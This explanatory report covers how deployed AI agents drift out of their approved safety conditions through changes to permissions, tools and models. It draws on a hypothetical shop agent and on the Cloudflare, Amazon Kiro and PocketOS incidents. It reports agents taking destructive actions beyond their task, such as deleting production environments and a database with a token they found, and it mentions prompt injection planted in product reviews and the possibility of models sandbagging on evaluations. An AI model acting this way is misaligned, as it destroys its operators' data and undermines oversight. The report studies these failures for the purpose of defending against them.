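# Keeping deployed AI systems within their approved safety envelope as infrastructure and permissions change

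## How an approved AI system leaves the conditions it was approved under

Companies and public bodies usually test and approve an AI system before customers or staff use it. The tests cover one version of the model, one set of software tools, certain data and certain limits on what the system can reach over the network, and the results hold for that configuration. The configuration then keeps changing, as all software does. Engineers upgrade components, administrators tidy up access rights, and a supplier retires one model and offers another. Most of the people who make these changes have never seen the approval and have no reason to think their changes affect it.

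The *safety envelope* is the full set of conditions under which the reviewers judged the system safe enough to run. An *approved condition* is one of these, such as "the system cannot reach the internet". The *baseline* is the recorded configuration that the reviewers approved, which anyone can later compare with the running system. *Drift* is any departure of the running system or its surroundings from the approved conditions, intended or not. The baseline usually covers less than the envelope because some conditions, unlike a refund limit, are hard to record in a file. One example is the reviewers' belief that the model is too weak to do a particular kind of damage.

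### A support agent and its six conditions

Take an online shop that runs a customer-support *agent*, an AI model that acts through software tools and does not only answer in text. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model produces a *tool call*, a request to run a function, in this case one that looks up the order. Ordinary software runs the function and hands back the result, and the model decides what to do next, which may be another tool call that issues a refund. The shop's reviewers approved this agent on six conditions:

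1. The model version and the system prompt (the standing instructions that the shop places before every conversation) stay fixed.
2. The agent has two tools: order lookup, and refunds of up to $100.
3. It can read only the help articles and the orders of the customer it is serving.
4. It has no outbound network access, so it cannot send anything to an outside address.
5. Only signed-in customers can reach it.
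6. The reviewers are right about what the model is capable of. In particular, they judged that it could not work out how to misuse the lookup tool to get at the database behind it.

Conditions 2 to 5 depend on the shop's ordinary systems for managing access, which people other than the reviewers maintain. The agent has an identity in these systems, much as an employee does. Administrators attach permissions to a *role*, such as "support", and every identity with that role gets them. A *token* is a string of characters that a program presents to prove which identity it is acting for. The system receiving it checks the token, not the program presenting it. An identity's *effective permissions* are everything it can do through its roles, its tokens and the rights it inherits from elsewhere. They can be hard to determine because different administrators manage them in different systems. If the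 agent has the "support" role, it also gets any new right that an administrator adds to that role for the human staff.

An *endpoint* is a network address at which a system accepts requests. Condition 5 depends on a login check in front of the agent's endpoint. A developer who opens another endpoint for testing without that check breaks the condition, even though the public endpoint is as secure as before.

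The help articles reach the model through *retrieval*. When a question comes in, software searches a collection of documents and copies the most relevant passages into the text that the model reads. Whether Condition 3 holds therefore depends partly on what the search covers. It also matters who can write to the collection, since a model sometimes follows instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document.

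Security engineers and regulators use the word "authorization" for different things. To an engineer it usually means *per-request authorization*, a decision at each tool call on whether to allow that call, such as whether this agent may refund $60 on this order. The shop can write the rule for such decisions in a policy language, a notation that a machine can enforce. To a government official, authorization is permission to operate a whole system. A system can easily keep one kind of authorization without the other. For example, every refund may pass its check even though the official who approved the system doesn't know about many of the tools now attached to it.

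### What fails when a condition fails

In a *safety case*, an organisation sets out step by step why it considers a system acceptably safe for one particular use and setting, and backs the reasoning with evidence. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two as the things a safety case needs. The argument also relies on assumptions.

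For the shop, the claim might be that wrongful refunds will cost a trivial amount. The evidence might be that testers tried 400 times to talk the agent into a refund it should have denied, and succeeded twice. The argument is that two successes at no more than $100 each cost at most $200, or 50 cents an attempt, which the shop can afford. The assumptions are that the cap stays at $100, the model stays the same, and real fraudsters are about as persistent as the testers were.

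Now a manager raises the cap to $500 for the Christmas season. The test record is still accurate, but the ceiling on the loss has gone from 50 cents an attempt to $2.50. Even that is optimistic, because a prize five times larger will attract people who would not have bothered before. The shop can redo this calculation when the cap changes, but not when the supplier swaps the model, because the two-in-400 result came from the old model and can't be converted into a rate for the new one. Evidence can lose a little of its force or nearly all of it, depending on which condition has changed.

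Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the same point about outside audits of the leading AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They write that a conclusion that was accurate on the day can mislead within days or weeks as models, the software around them and users' behaviour change. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding and the conditions under which it is valid, and they want the finding to lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer holds. In most organisations, by contrast, an approval stands until somebody withdraws it, and the shop can withdraw or revise its safety case only after somebody notices a reason to.

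### Three ways out of the envelope

In the simplest case, someone changes the system itself. Customers keep asking to redirect parcels, so the shop's product team gives the agent a third tool, which changes the delivery address. Condition 2 no longer holds, and the change creates a real risk. A fraudster with access to a customer's account can now have the agent send the parcel to a new address, then claim it never arrived and collect a refund. The testers could not have tried this combination because the address tool did not exist yet. This is still the easiest route to police. The change has an author and a date, and it passes through the team that runs the agent, so a review can catch it before it takes effect.

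An agent can also leave its approved conditions when something it depends on changes, even if nobody touches the agent itself. Suppose an administrator in another department lets the "support" role read all orders, so that telephone staff can help callers who have forgotten their passwords. The change is sensible, but the lookup tool relied on the role's old limits, and it now returns anybody's orders to anyone who asks cleverly enough. Condition 3 has failed, but an engineer who compares only the agent's code, prompt and list of tools with the approved baseline will find nothing wrong. The comparison also has to cover what the agent's identity can do, the network rules, and the model that the supplier actually serves under the same name.

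The hardest departure to see is one in which the configuration, including the model, prompt and tools, stays the same but the judgement behind the approval becomes outdated. Suppose that in spring the reviewers concluded that the model could not use the lookup tool to break into the database. In autumn a security researcher publishes a way of prompting that gets the same model to do it. Condition 6 was never true, and this now matters because the method is public. Comparing files will not reveal the problem, so somebody has to repeat the tests with the new method or keep watch on what outsiders discover.

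Condition 6 was the weakest of the six from the start. Buhl and colleagues list as an open problem how far anyone can rely on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Testers may fail to draw out an ability the model has, and future models might "sandbag", or deliberately do worse on a test than they could. The shop can verify a refund limit by reading it, but its only evidence that a model can't do something is that particular testers, using the methods available at the time, failed to get the model to do it.

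### Operating limits for cars

Engineers in other fields faced this problem long before anyone deployed AI agents. The closest equivalent to the safety envelope is the *operational design domain* in automated driving, which is the set of conditions a driving system is designed to operate in. ISO 14812, an international vocabulary for transport systems, gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled motorways, in slow traffic, in fair weather and on well-maintained roads. The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles*, provides a taxonomy and a format for describing such a domain, which companies can use when they build safety cases.

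The law has started to require people to check and manage the domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers, among other things, cars that park themselves. Before the feature switches on, the conditions for using it must match the domain, including, where relevant, whether anyone is sitting in the car. If the car relies on outside information, such as from equipment in the car park, that information must stay available and secure while the feature is running. If the car seems to have left the domain, say because its positioning was briefly inaccurate, but proves to be inside, it may drive on without first going into a safe stop. This rule deals with false alarms, which are a problem for any scheme that compares a running system with its limits. The operating manual must also contain a process for assessing planned changes to the domain.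 For the shop, the equivalent would be a rule that nobody widens the "support" role without first finding out which agents hold it.

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved global regulations for driverless vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations would require manufacturers to run audited safety management over a driving system's whole life cycle and to monitor its performance continuously once it is on the road. They are not yet binding, because a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives the states concerned six months to object. The draft regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

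The comparison with cars is limited because a car can measure much of its domain itself, including its speed, its position and the rain on the windscreen. People change the support agent's permissions out of its view, so it can't detect what those permissions are unless somebody builds a way for it to check.

### Why careful people cross the boundary

An operational design domain specifies the limits but doesn't explain why competent organisations end up outside them. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation that people in the field still use. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that all work takes place in a space with three boundaries, beyond which the business fails economically, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work is no longer acceptably safe. Managers push away from economic failure by cutting costs, and workers push away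 from overload by reducing effort. Inside the space, people constantly try out small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. The two pressures steer these variations, so work migrates towards the safety boundary without anyone deciding that it should.

When a system has several defences against the same accident, the migration is harder to see, because breaching one defence has no visible effect while the others hold. How close one person is to danger then depends on which defences other people have already breached, possibly in a different department or firm. Rasmussen's main illustration is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Extra equipment, overloaded lorries, too many passengers, a transfer to an unfamiliar port and a hurried schedule all contributed, and they came from separate decision makers who were each trying to save money in their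 own area.

The same thing can happen on a small scale at the shop, through two changes that wouldn't look reckless to a colleague. The content team adds customers' product reviews to the collection that the agent searches, because the reviews answer questions that the help articles don't. This breaches condition 3, but a malicious instruction hidden in a review cannot get a customer's details out of the shop while the network is closed. Some weeks later, the network team opens outbound access so that the agent can fetch parcel-tracking pages. This breaches condition 4, but it would be fairly harmless if the agent read only what the shop had written. With both changes in place, a stranger could post a review that tells the agent to send order details to an outside address, and the network would no longer block it.

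Rasmussen doubts the obvious remedies. If engineers widen the safety margin, people adapt and use it up, and safety campaigns push work back from the boundary only while they last. In Rasmussen's view, it is more promising to identify the boundaries explicitly and make them visible to the people whose work brings them near. For the shop, that means showing both teams the six conditions. The argument draws largely on accidents that investigators reconstructed afterwards, which show how organisations reached the boundary but not how many others felt the same pressures and stayed clear of it.

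### Practical drift

In aviation, part of this is called *practical drift*. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, a study of the disaster, the army officer Snook completes the explanation with practical drift, which he defines as the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

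The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, has since put the idea into its guidance. Its *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* draws a system's planned performance as a straight line starting on the day of deployment. The line assumes that the technology is available, that staff have the training and motivation to use it as intended, and that procedures will govern what both people and machines do. Actual performance drifts from this line. The causes listed in the manual include procedures that nobody can follow as planned, new components, and interactions with other systems. Staff keep the system running with workarounds, some of which bypass existing safety controls. The earlier an organisation notices the drift, the more easily it can intervene, but correcting it once is not enough. Baron, a human-factors consultant writing for the Flight Safety Foundation,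 describes an airline whose staff had procedures for handing over between shifts but did not use them. The airline returned to the procedures after an accident, and Baron expects organisations in that position to drift again with time.

Denney and Pai (2024) apply the idea to machine learning in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along the runway, using a neural network to estimate its position from optical sensors. The danger is that it strays from the centre line and runs off the side. Safeguards including monitoring while the system runs, a handover when the network's estimate fails, and emergency braking reduce the risk from "medium" to "low" on a standard aviation scale. In the example, "low" is the level that the authorities approved.

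Then the operators want more aircraft on the runway, so on dry, clear days they let the aircraft drift a little further from the line, or they wait a little longer before disengaging the network. Nothing bad happens, so nobody regards the new practice as a violation, though it contradicts the safety case. Denney and Pai compare it to driving above the speed limit to keep up with traffic, which is not always unsafe but is generally riskier.

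A clean record is weak evidence that the risk is still at the approved level. Their illustrative target is one overrun in a million taxi operations. If the looser practice has made overruns ten times as likely, there is still about a 90 per cent chance that no aircraft leaves the runway in 10,000 operations, compared with 99 per cent at the approved level. An operator who sees 10,000 uneventful operations can therefore hardly tell whether the risk has risen, and a shop whose agent has never leaked an order is in much the same position.

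Practical drift is narrower than drift as defined above. It develops gradually from people's daily habits, whereas the broader definition also covers sudden changes, such as a single edit to a role that takes an AI system out of its envelope in a second. Drift is not always dangerous. Denney and Pai acknowledge that a system may perform better, with no harm to safety, after parts of its safety argument have become invalid. The organisation has still lost its grounds for believing that the system is safe, and it needs new ones.

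### Runtime assurance for AI agents

For AI agents, the broadest recent statement of the problem is in the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, academics and government safety institutes, worked on it around a meeting in May 2026. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks. One of these, *runtime assurance*, is that an agent's actions and accumulated memory should continue to satisfy the properties that reviewers validated, even as its inputs and surroundings change. This matters because an agent that works for long periods, remembers earlier sessions and takes in outside information may stop behaving as it did when reviewers approved it. Operators should be able to detect when an agent has drifted and act before this causes harm.

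The companion report recommends that developers check new information before it enters an agent's long-term memory and keep saved states they can restore. It also recommends that the organisation deploying the agent keep sessions apart and decide in advance what will make it intervene, and that cloud providers clear each session's memory when it ends. Whoever monitors the agent must not depend on its reports about itself. The report also rejects treating approval as a one-time decision and calls for reassessment for as long as the agent operates.

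Most of these measures protect the agent's memory, its context and the documents it takes in. They would do little for a support agent that forgets every conversation and whose problem is that its role has grown. The companion report covers permissions under a separate principle, *least privilege*, by which an agent should have no more rights than its current task requires. It covers model changes under a principle on identity, by which developers should signal any material change so that others can renew the agent's credentials. The contributors call their findings exploratory. One of the remaining gaps they list is that current practice treats an agent's tools as unchanging, which leaves configuration errors and risky connections partly unaddressed.

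## A database permission change that broke a machine-learning model: Cloudflare, November 2025

A change like the one to the shop's "support" role caused an outage at a real company, Cloudflare, on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, where it blocks attacks and stores copies of pages so that they load faster. The outage hit ChatGPT, Spotify, Uber, X and thousands of other sites, according to Gergely Orosz in *Cloudflare takes down half the internet*. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, a detailed account published within hours, Cloudflare's chief executive traces the failure to a change in database permissions that engineers had made to improve security and reliability (Prince, 2025).

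The model that broke was a conventional classifier, which scores web traffic and takes no actions of its own. The harm was that people could not reach websites. The case shows how a permission change can affect several systems in turn and break a model that nobody had changed, but it offers little evidence about how an agent might misuse its permissions.

### The model and its feature file

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate how likely it is that each request came from a program, so that customers can keep out unwanted bots. Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot scores* defines a scale from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly a person). Customers write their own rules based on the score. An obvious rule is to block every request that scores below 30, the range Cloudflare associates with bots.

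The model evaluates a request using about 60 traits, called *features*. Every machine in the network needs a copy of the file that lists them. Software rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to all the machines at once, because bot operators change their tactics quickly. The program that read the file had room for 200 features, a limit its developers had set so that it could reserve the memory in advance.

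### How the list grew

The list of features came from a database query. Cloudflare uses ClickHouse, database software that splits a large table across many machines. Each machine keeps its portion in a database called *r0*. Users normally query another database, *default*, whose tables collect the data from the r0 tables on all the machines. The feature query requested the name and type of every column in a table called "http_requests_features", and each column became a feature. The query didn't specify a database and didn't need to, because a user who listed columns saw only those in default.

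When someone queried default, ClickHouse fetched the data from r0 through a single shared system account. The engineers wanted it to use the account of whoever had started the query, so that limits and permissions would apply to each user and one user's bad query would not affect the others. Users already had implicit access to the r0 tables. At 11:05 UTC the engineers deployed a change that made this access explicit, which also made the r0 tables visible in listings. The same query now returned the columns from default and their duplicates from r0.

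The duplicates pushed the file past 200 features. Doubling 60 gives only 120, and Prince writes that the number of rows more than doubled but doesn't explain how it passed 200. A file with 120 entries would have been within the limit, so the network would presumably have loaded it and the model would have run with every feature listed twice. That might have had no effect, or it might have made the scores wrong without causing a crash that revealed the problem.

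### A crash and a wrong score

Every request to Cloudflare passes through a program called a proxy, which applies each customer's security settings. In November 2025 the company was moving customers from an old proxy to a new one, and the bad file reached both.

The new proxy crashed. Its code checked the number of features and returned an error because there were too many. The code handled that result with *unwrap*, a method in the Rust programming language that stops the program on an error, so visitors got an error page. Cloudflare counts such errors continuously, and an automated test caught the problem within minutes.

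The old proxy kept running and returned no errors, but it failed to calculate bot scores and gave all traffic a zero. Cloudflare's documentation defines zero as "not computed", but a simple rule against scores below 30 would still treat every visitor as a bot. Prince writes that customers with blocking rules would have seen large numbers of false positives, meaning the rules turned away real people, but he gives no count. Customers who did not use the score in their rules saw no effect.

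The crash was far easier to detect than the zero scores. A zero looks like any other score, and the customer's rule works exactly as written. To notice the fault, someone has to monitor the scores themselves, for instance the share of traffic that scores below 30. Cloudflare had tools for this. *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* (Means, 2024) explains how the company compared the model's scores with traffic whose origin it already knew. When the model once began to flag real visitors as bots, engineers saw its accuracy fall on home internet connections, where most traffic comes from people, and reversed a software release before it reached most data centres. When Means wrote, Cloudflare was still only planning automatic alerts on the model's accuracy.

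The old proxy's default score of zero at least caused traffic to be blocked rather than let through, so the people affected could complain. If the default had been 99, bots would have passed every rule, and customers would have had much less reason to look for a problem.

### Two hours to find the cause

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change |
| 11:28 | First errors appear in customers' traffic (Prince's main text gives 11:20) |
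| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two affected services to the old proxy |
| 13:37 | The team is confident that the bot file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the creation and distribution of new files |
| 14:30 | A good file goes out to the whole network, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

The permission change reached the ClickHouse machines in stages. Every five minutes the query ran on some part of the cluster, and it produced a bad file only if that part already had the change. The whole network failed, recovered and failed again until every machine had the change and the failure became constant. Prince calls this very unusual for an internal error. The team suspected a botnet that had recently launched very large attacks, and became more suspicious when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on outside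 infrastructure, coincidentally went down at the same time.

gucci-on-fleek, a user of the forum Hacker News, asked why nobody had simply reversed all recent changes. The chief executive replied that the team had first believed in an attack, then had no way to insert a good file into the distribution queue, and finally had to restart programs on a great many machines. Better error messages would also have helped. Orosz thinks that logging the error at the line that produced it, with an alert when such errors spiked, could have saved an hour or two.

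Engineers normally release a change in stages to limit damage and make faults easier to trace. Here, one updated part of the database was enough to produce a file that went to the entire network, and the stages only made the symptoms harder to interpret. Staging the permission change could have helped if someone had checked the bot file as each group of machines got the new permissions.

### The condition nobody wrote down

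The bot model depended on the query returning results from only one database, a condition nobody had recorded in a baseline. The shop's lookup tool depended in the same way on the old limits of the "support" role. On the morning of 18 November, an engineer comparing the system with its records would have found the model, query and proxy code unchanged from the day before. A review of the permission change could easily have missed the problem too. Reviewers usually check whether such a change gives anyone access to new data. This one did not, since users could already access the r0 tables and the change only added those tables to the listings.

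*Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on Surfing Complexity, Lorin Hochstein's blog about software failures, argues against blaming whoever wrote the query or the unwrap, because people make decisions that seem sensible given what they know at the time. Prince's account doesn't show what the programmers were thinking. Whoever wrote the query may never have considered a second database, since none was visible.

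### What would have caught the breach

The smallest repair is to name the database in the query, which takes one line, but someone has to know about the assumption first. Orosz knows of no good way to test in advance how a permission change will affect all the queries that depend on it, so it is more realistic to check the file that the query produces.

Cloudflare trusted the file because its own software had generated it. The checks that programmers routinely run on user data would have worked here. A list of features should never contain the same name twice, so a test for duplicates would have rejected the file even at 120 entries. A limit on the number of features would also have worked if the software that built the file had enforced it, with a threshold near the usual 60. The existing limit of 200 was enforced in the last program in the chain, which could only crash when the file exceeded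 it.

These checks are possible even when the file must go out quickly. Another commenter in the Hacker News discussion pointed out that trying to load the file on a test machine would have exposed the fault, and that a few minutes is enough time to do this. Releasing the file to a small share of the network first would have confined the crash to that share.

Each machine could also have kept using the last good file. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan published on 19 December, concludes that with sensible defaults for a corrupted file, the network would at worst have lost some recent fine-tuning of its bot detection. If there is no good file, the designers have to choose between *failing open*, which here means letting traffic through without a score, and *failing closed*, which means stopping it. Cloudflare chose to fail open for bot scores. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes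 on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats this choice as a trade-off between security and reliability. For most websites, a few unfiltered bots are better than no visitors. The shop should probably fail closed, because if its software cannot load the refund limit, failing open would keep the agent running without one of the conditions on which the reviewers approved it.

### The repairs and two more outages

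In November Prince promised four fixes. Cloudflare would check its own generated configuration files as strictly as it checks users' input. It would add more global kill switches, which turn a feature off everywhere at once. It would also stop error reports from using up the machines' resources and review how each part of the proxy behaves when something goes wrong.

The next outage came on 5 December and affected about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic for about 25 minutes. Engineers were protecting customers against a newly published vulnerability (Cloudflare, 2025). They released the main change gradually, but an internal testing tool did not work with it. They turned the tool off with a kill switch, through a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds. Nobody had used the kill switch on that type of rule before, and it triggered a bug that had been in the old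 proxy for years. This time the old proxy returned the errors and the new one was unaffected. The company wrote that the changes it had planned after the November outage would have helped, but that it had not finished deploying them.

According to the December repair plan, both outages involved configuration changes that skipped the gradual release process Cloudflare uses for new software. New software goes first to employees, then to growing shares of customers, and the system automatically reverses the release if it detects a problem. Cloudflare promised to use the same process for configuration changes on all production systems by the end of March 2026.

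That work caused another outage. Some customers bring their own internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet. Staff used to remove these by hand on request, until engineers replaced that step with an automatic task. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the task was supposed to fetch only the addresses awaiting deletion. Because it sent the "pending_delete" setting without a value, the server returned every address on the list, and the task began deleting them. About 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks went offline before an engineer stopped it, and full recovery took six hours. The tests had covered the steps a customer would take, but not a task that made changes without a customer's input. As in November, a query returned far more than its author expected, and the next program acted on the result without checking it. The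 damage was smaller than in November, partly because the task worked through the list gradually.

Cloudflare announced on 1 May 2026 that the programme was complete (*Code Orange*, 2026). A new internal system releases configuration in steps, monitors the effects and automatically reverses bad changes. Services must now check that input from other systems is in the expected state, and an AI tool reviews all code against this and other rules. Cloudflare expects that if the November change happened again, machines would reject the unreadable file and keep the old one, and that the fault would reach only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

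This is Cloudflare's own forecast. The completion report describes a drill in which more than 200 staff practised emergency access, but no exercise in which engineers fed the network a bad feature file. Cloudflare had also promised to cover all production systems, but now says that configuration no longer goes out instantly "in most cases". The new protections are strongest against files that the software cannot read. A file that loads normally but produces wrong scores could still spread, because each team chooses which measurements count as failure for its own service, and error rates would not have revealed the zero scores from the old proxy.

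## An AI agent working with an engineer's permissions: Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

A month after the Cloudflare incident, a permission fault at Amazon involved an agent that could change the company's own systems, whereas Cloudflare's bot model could only score traffic. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, was interrupted in one of the two Amazon Web Services (AWS) regions in mainland China. Engineers had been making changes with Kiro, an agent that writes code and runs commands, which Amazon had launched that July. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription and has pushed its own employees to use it, with a goal of 80 per cent weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

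The damage was slight. The incident is worth studying because Amazon and some of its employees blame different things for it.

### What the Financial Times reported and what Amazon replied

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times account, published on 20 February 2026, from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing resources the service ran on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. A senior employee described at least two such outages, in which engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervening,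 as "small but entirely foreseeable". Another involved a different Amazon tool, Q Developer.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and had prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorization before every action unless the user configures it otherwise. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. It rejected as "entirely false" the claim that a second event had affected AWS. According to The Decoder, Amazon had also said that the second incident did not affect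 a customer-facing service, so there may still have been an internal problem.

Both sides agree that Cost Explorer went down in December, that an engineer was using Kiro at the time, and that the engineer's role allowed more than it should have. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access (access to the systems customers use) only after the event, which fits the sources' statement that nobody else had to approve the change. In its public reply, Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted or whether Kiro chose the deletion.

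The two accounts also complement each other. The newspaper's sources explain that an environment disappeared because an agent chose a drastic repair, and Amazon explains why nothing prevented it.

### How an agent gets its operator's permissions

When an engineer signs in to a cloud service, the service issues credentials for a role. A coding agent on the engineer's computer normally runs its commands with those credentials. The service receives a request that looks exactly like one from the engineer and carries it out if the role allows the action.

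An identity usually holds several grants. If each grant G is a set of permitted actions, and D is the set of actions that administrators have explicitly denied, the effective permissions E are

E = (G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ … ∪ Gₙ) − D

An identity's permissions are the union of its grants, so a new grant can add to what the identity may do but never take anything away. A limit in one grant therefore doesn't limit the identity, since another grant may allow what the first leaves out. Some permissions also let their holder create others, so an identity that can edit roles effectively has every permission it could give itself.

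Suppose that reviewers approve a coding agent because it asks before acting and because two people approve every production change. The agent's software does the asking, and the user can configure it. The second person's approval is usually a step in the process for releasing new code. If the agent's role can change production directly, the cloud service will accept a deletion that skipped both checks. The public accounts of the Kiro incident don't establish whether the engineer had switched off the prompts or had clicked "yes" to the deletion. Even a prompt would have required only one person's approval.

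### How the shop could lose its $100 limit

The support agent could leave its envelope in the same way. Suppose the shop enforces the refund limit in its payment system, through a grant that lets the "support" role refund up to $100. The agent's refund tool passes on whatever amount the model requests. In January the finance department discovers that a fault has charged several hundred customers twice. An administrator adds a "billing corrections" grant to the role, allowing refunds of any amount, so that the telephone staff can repay these customers. Finance accepts this because the staff's refund screen requires a supervisor's confirmation for anything over $100.

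The agent doesn't use that screen. Its tool calls the payment system directly, and the payment system now finds a grant that covers a $900 refund. The old grant still reads "up to $100", so an auditor who looks it up will conclude that condition 2 holds. The testers succeeded in two of 400 attempts, so if the most expensive order is $2,000, the upper limit on the expected loss rises from 50 cents to $10 an attempt.

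An explicit denial of refunds above $100, attached to the agent's own identity, would have stayed in force despite the new grant. The shop can write such a denial because its agent has an identity separate from the staff's. At Amazon, the agent was working under the engineer's role, so a denial would have blocked the engineer as well. If the shop writes its rules in a suitable policy language, software can also prove that a change grants no new permissions before the change goes live.

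### Whether the agent or the role was at fault

The chance of an incident like Amazon's is the chance that the agent attempts the deletion, multiplied by the chance that nothing blocks the attempt. The newspaper's sources focus on why the agent made the attempt, while Amazon focuses on why nothing blocked it. A narrower role would have stopped Kiro's plan with an error message. If Kiro had chosen a more cautious plan instead, the role would have stayed too broad without anyone noticing.

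Amazon is right that any tool could have done the same damage, but the risk also depends on how often a tool would do it. If an agent tried something this drastic once in 10,000 tasks, a team that gave it 200 tasks a day could expect an attempt about every 50 days. An engineer with the same excess permission might go for years without using it. In guidance from April 2026, AWS itself tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, and warns that the effects of misconfigured permissions grow quickly because agents work at machine speed.

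Which of the two was at fault hardly matters for the approval. Reviewers who approve an agent for production work also approve the role it runs under, whether or not they write the role down. If they assumed that the role could not delete a production environment, the system left its approved envelope when the role became too broad, possibly long before Kiro did anything. If they never considered the role, they had little basis for approving the agent.

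Blame matters to Kiro's other customers, who need to know whether to worry about the tool or their own access roles. Amazon has a commercial reason to blame the role, and the people who blame the tool are anonymous, so neither account settles the question. A similar dispute began in March 2026 after outages on Amazon's shopping site. According to press reports cited by Fortune (2026), internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and someone later deleted the reference. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

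### PocketOS and the token for web domains

Both companies involved agree that in April 2026 an AI agent deleted data nobody had asked it to delete, using a token far more powerful than its task needed. PocketOS makes software for car-rental firms and kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used a token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation Railway offers. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the production database and the backups stored with it.

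The agent's standing instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice to the model, and that the token system and the server have to enforce the limits. Crane also asked the agent for an explanation and published the answer as a confession. The mistake it describes, guessing that the deletion would affect only staging, is believable, but the model composed the explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the action.

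Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had complained that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Even a project token might not have been enough, because Railway limited these tokens by project and environment, not by type of operation. A token that could manage production domains could presumably also delete a production volume.

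Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but its API deleted the volume immediately. As with the supervisor's confirmation at the shop, the safeguard was only on the screen that people use, and the agent used the API instead. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions, as recorded in its *Changelog #0288* (2026).

### How organisations grant permissions to agents

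Surveys suggest that broad permissions are common. Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) compares the access of AI systems with that of employees. The Cloud Security Alliance industry association's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) looks at whose identity agents use. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a survey by the analyst firm EMA, and *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) covers one about Microsoft 365. The sponsors of all four surveys sell access-control or security products, so they benefit from alarming results.

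| Source | Sponsor | Respondents | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleport | Teleport | 205 infrastructure security leaders | 70% give AI systems more access than a person in the same role would get |
| Baron | Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals | 43% run agents under shared accounts, 31% under a person's identity and 36% under a dedicated identity (several answers possible) |
| Mascellino | Cequence Security | 202 technology and security leaders | 33% give agents only the access they need; 34% check authorization when the agent acts |
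| Poireault | Syskit | 327 IT and security decision-makers in the US and UK | 43% fully reviewed permissions before deploying AI tools; 9% let an agent inherit everything its deployer can do |

Respondents are more confident than these practices justify. In the EMA survey, 94 per cent were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only a third set permissions on that principle. In Baron's survey, 74 per cent agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary. The questions may explain the difference, since EMA asked about respondents' own agents, Baron asked about agents in general, and people tend to judge their own organisation more kindly.

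Teleport found that 76 per cent of organisations with over-privileged AI systems had an AI-related incident, against 17 per cent of those that limited access to what the task required. It concludes that restricting access is the most valuable step a company can take. The advice is sensible, but the comparison can't establish it. If 30 per cent of the sample limited access in this way, the 17 per cent figure represents about ten of about 60 organisations. Companies that give AI broad access may also use it more, which creates more opportunities for incidents, and a company that has just had an incident is more likely to describe its permissions as excessive. The same survey found that organisations confident in their AI deployment had more than twice the incident rate of the others, but that doesn't show that confidence causes incidents either.

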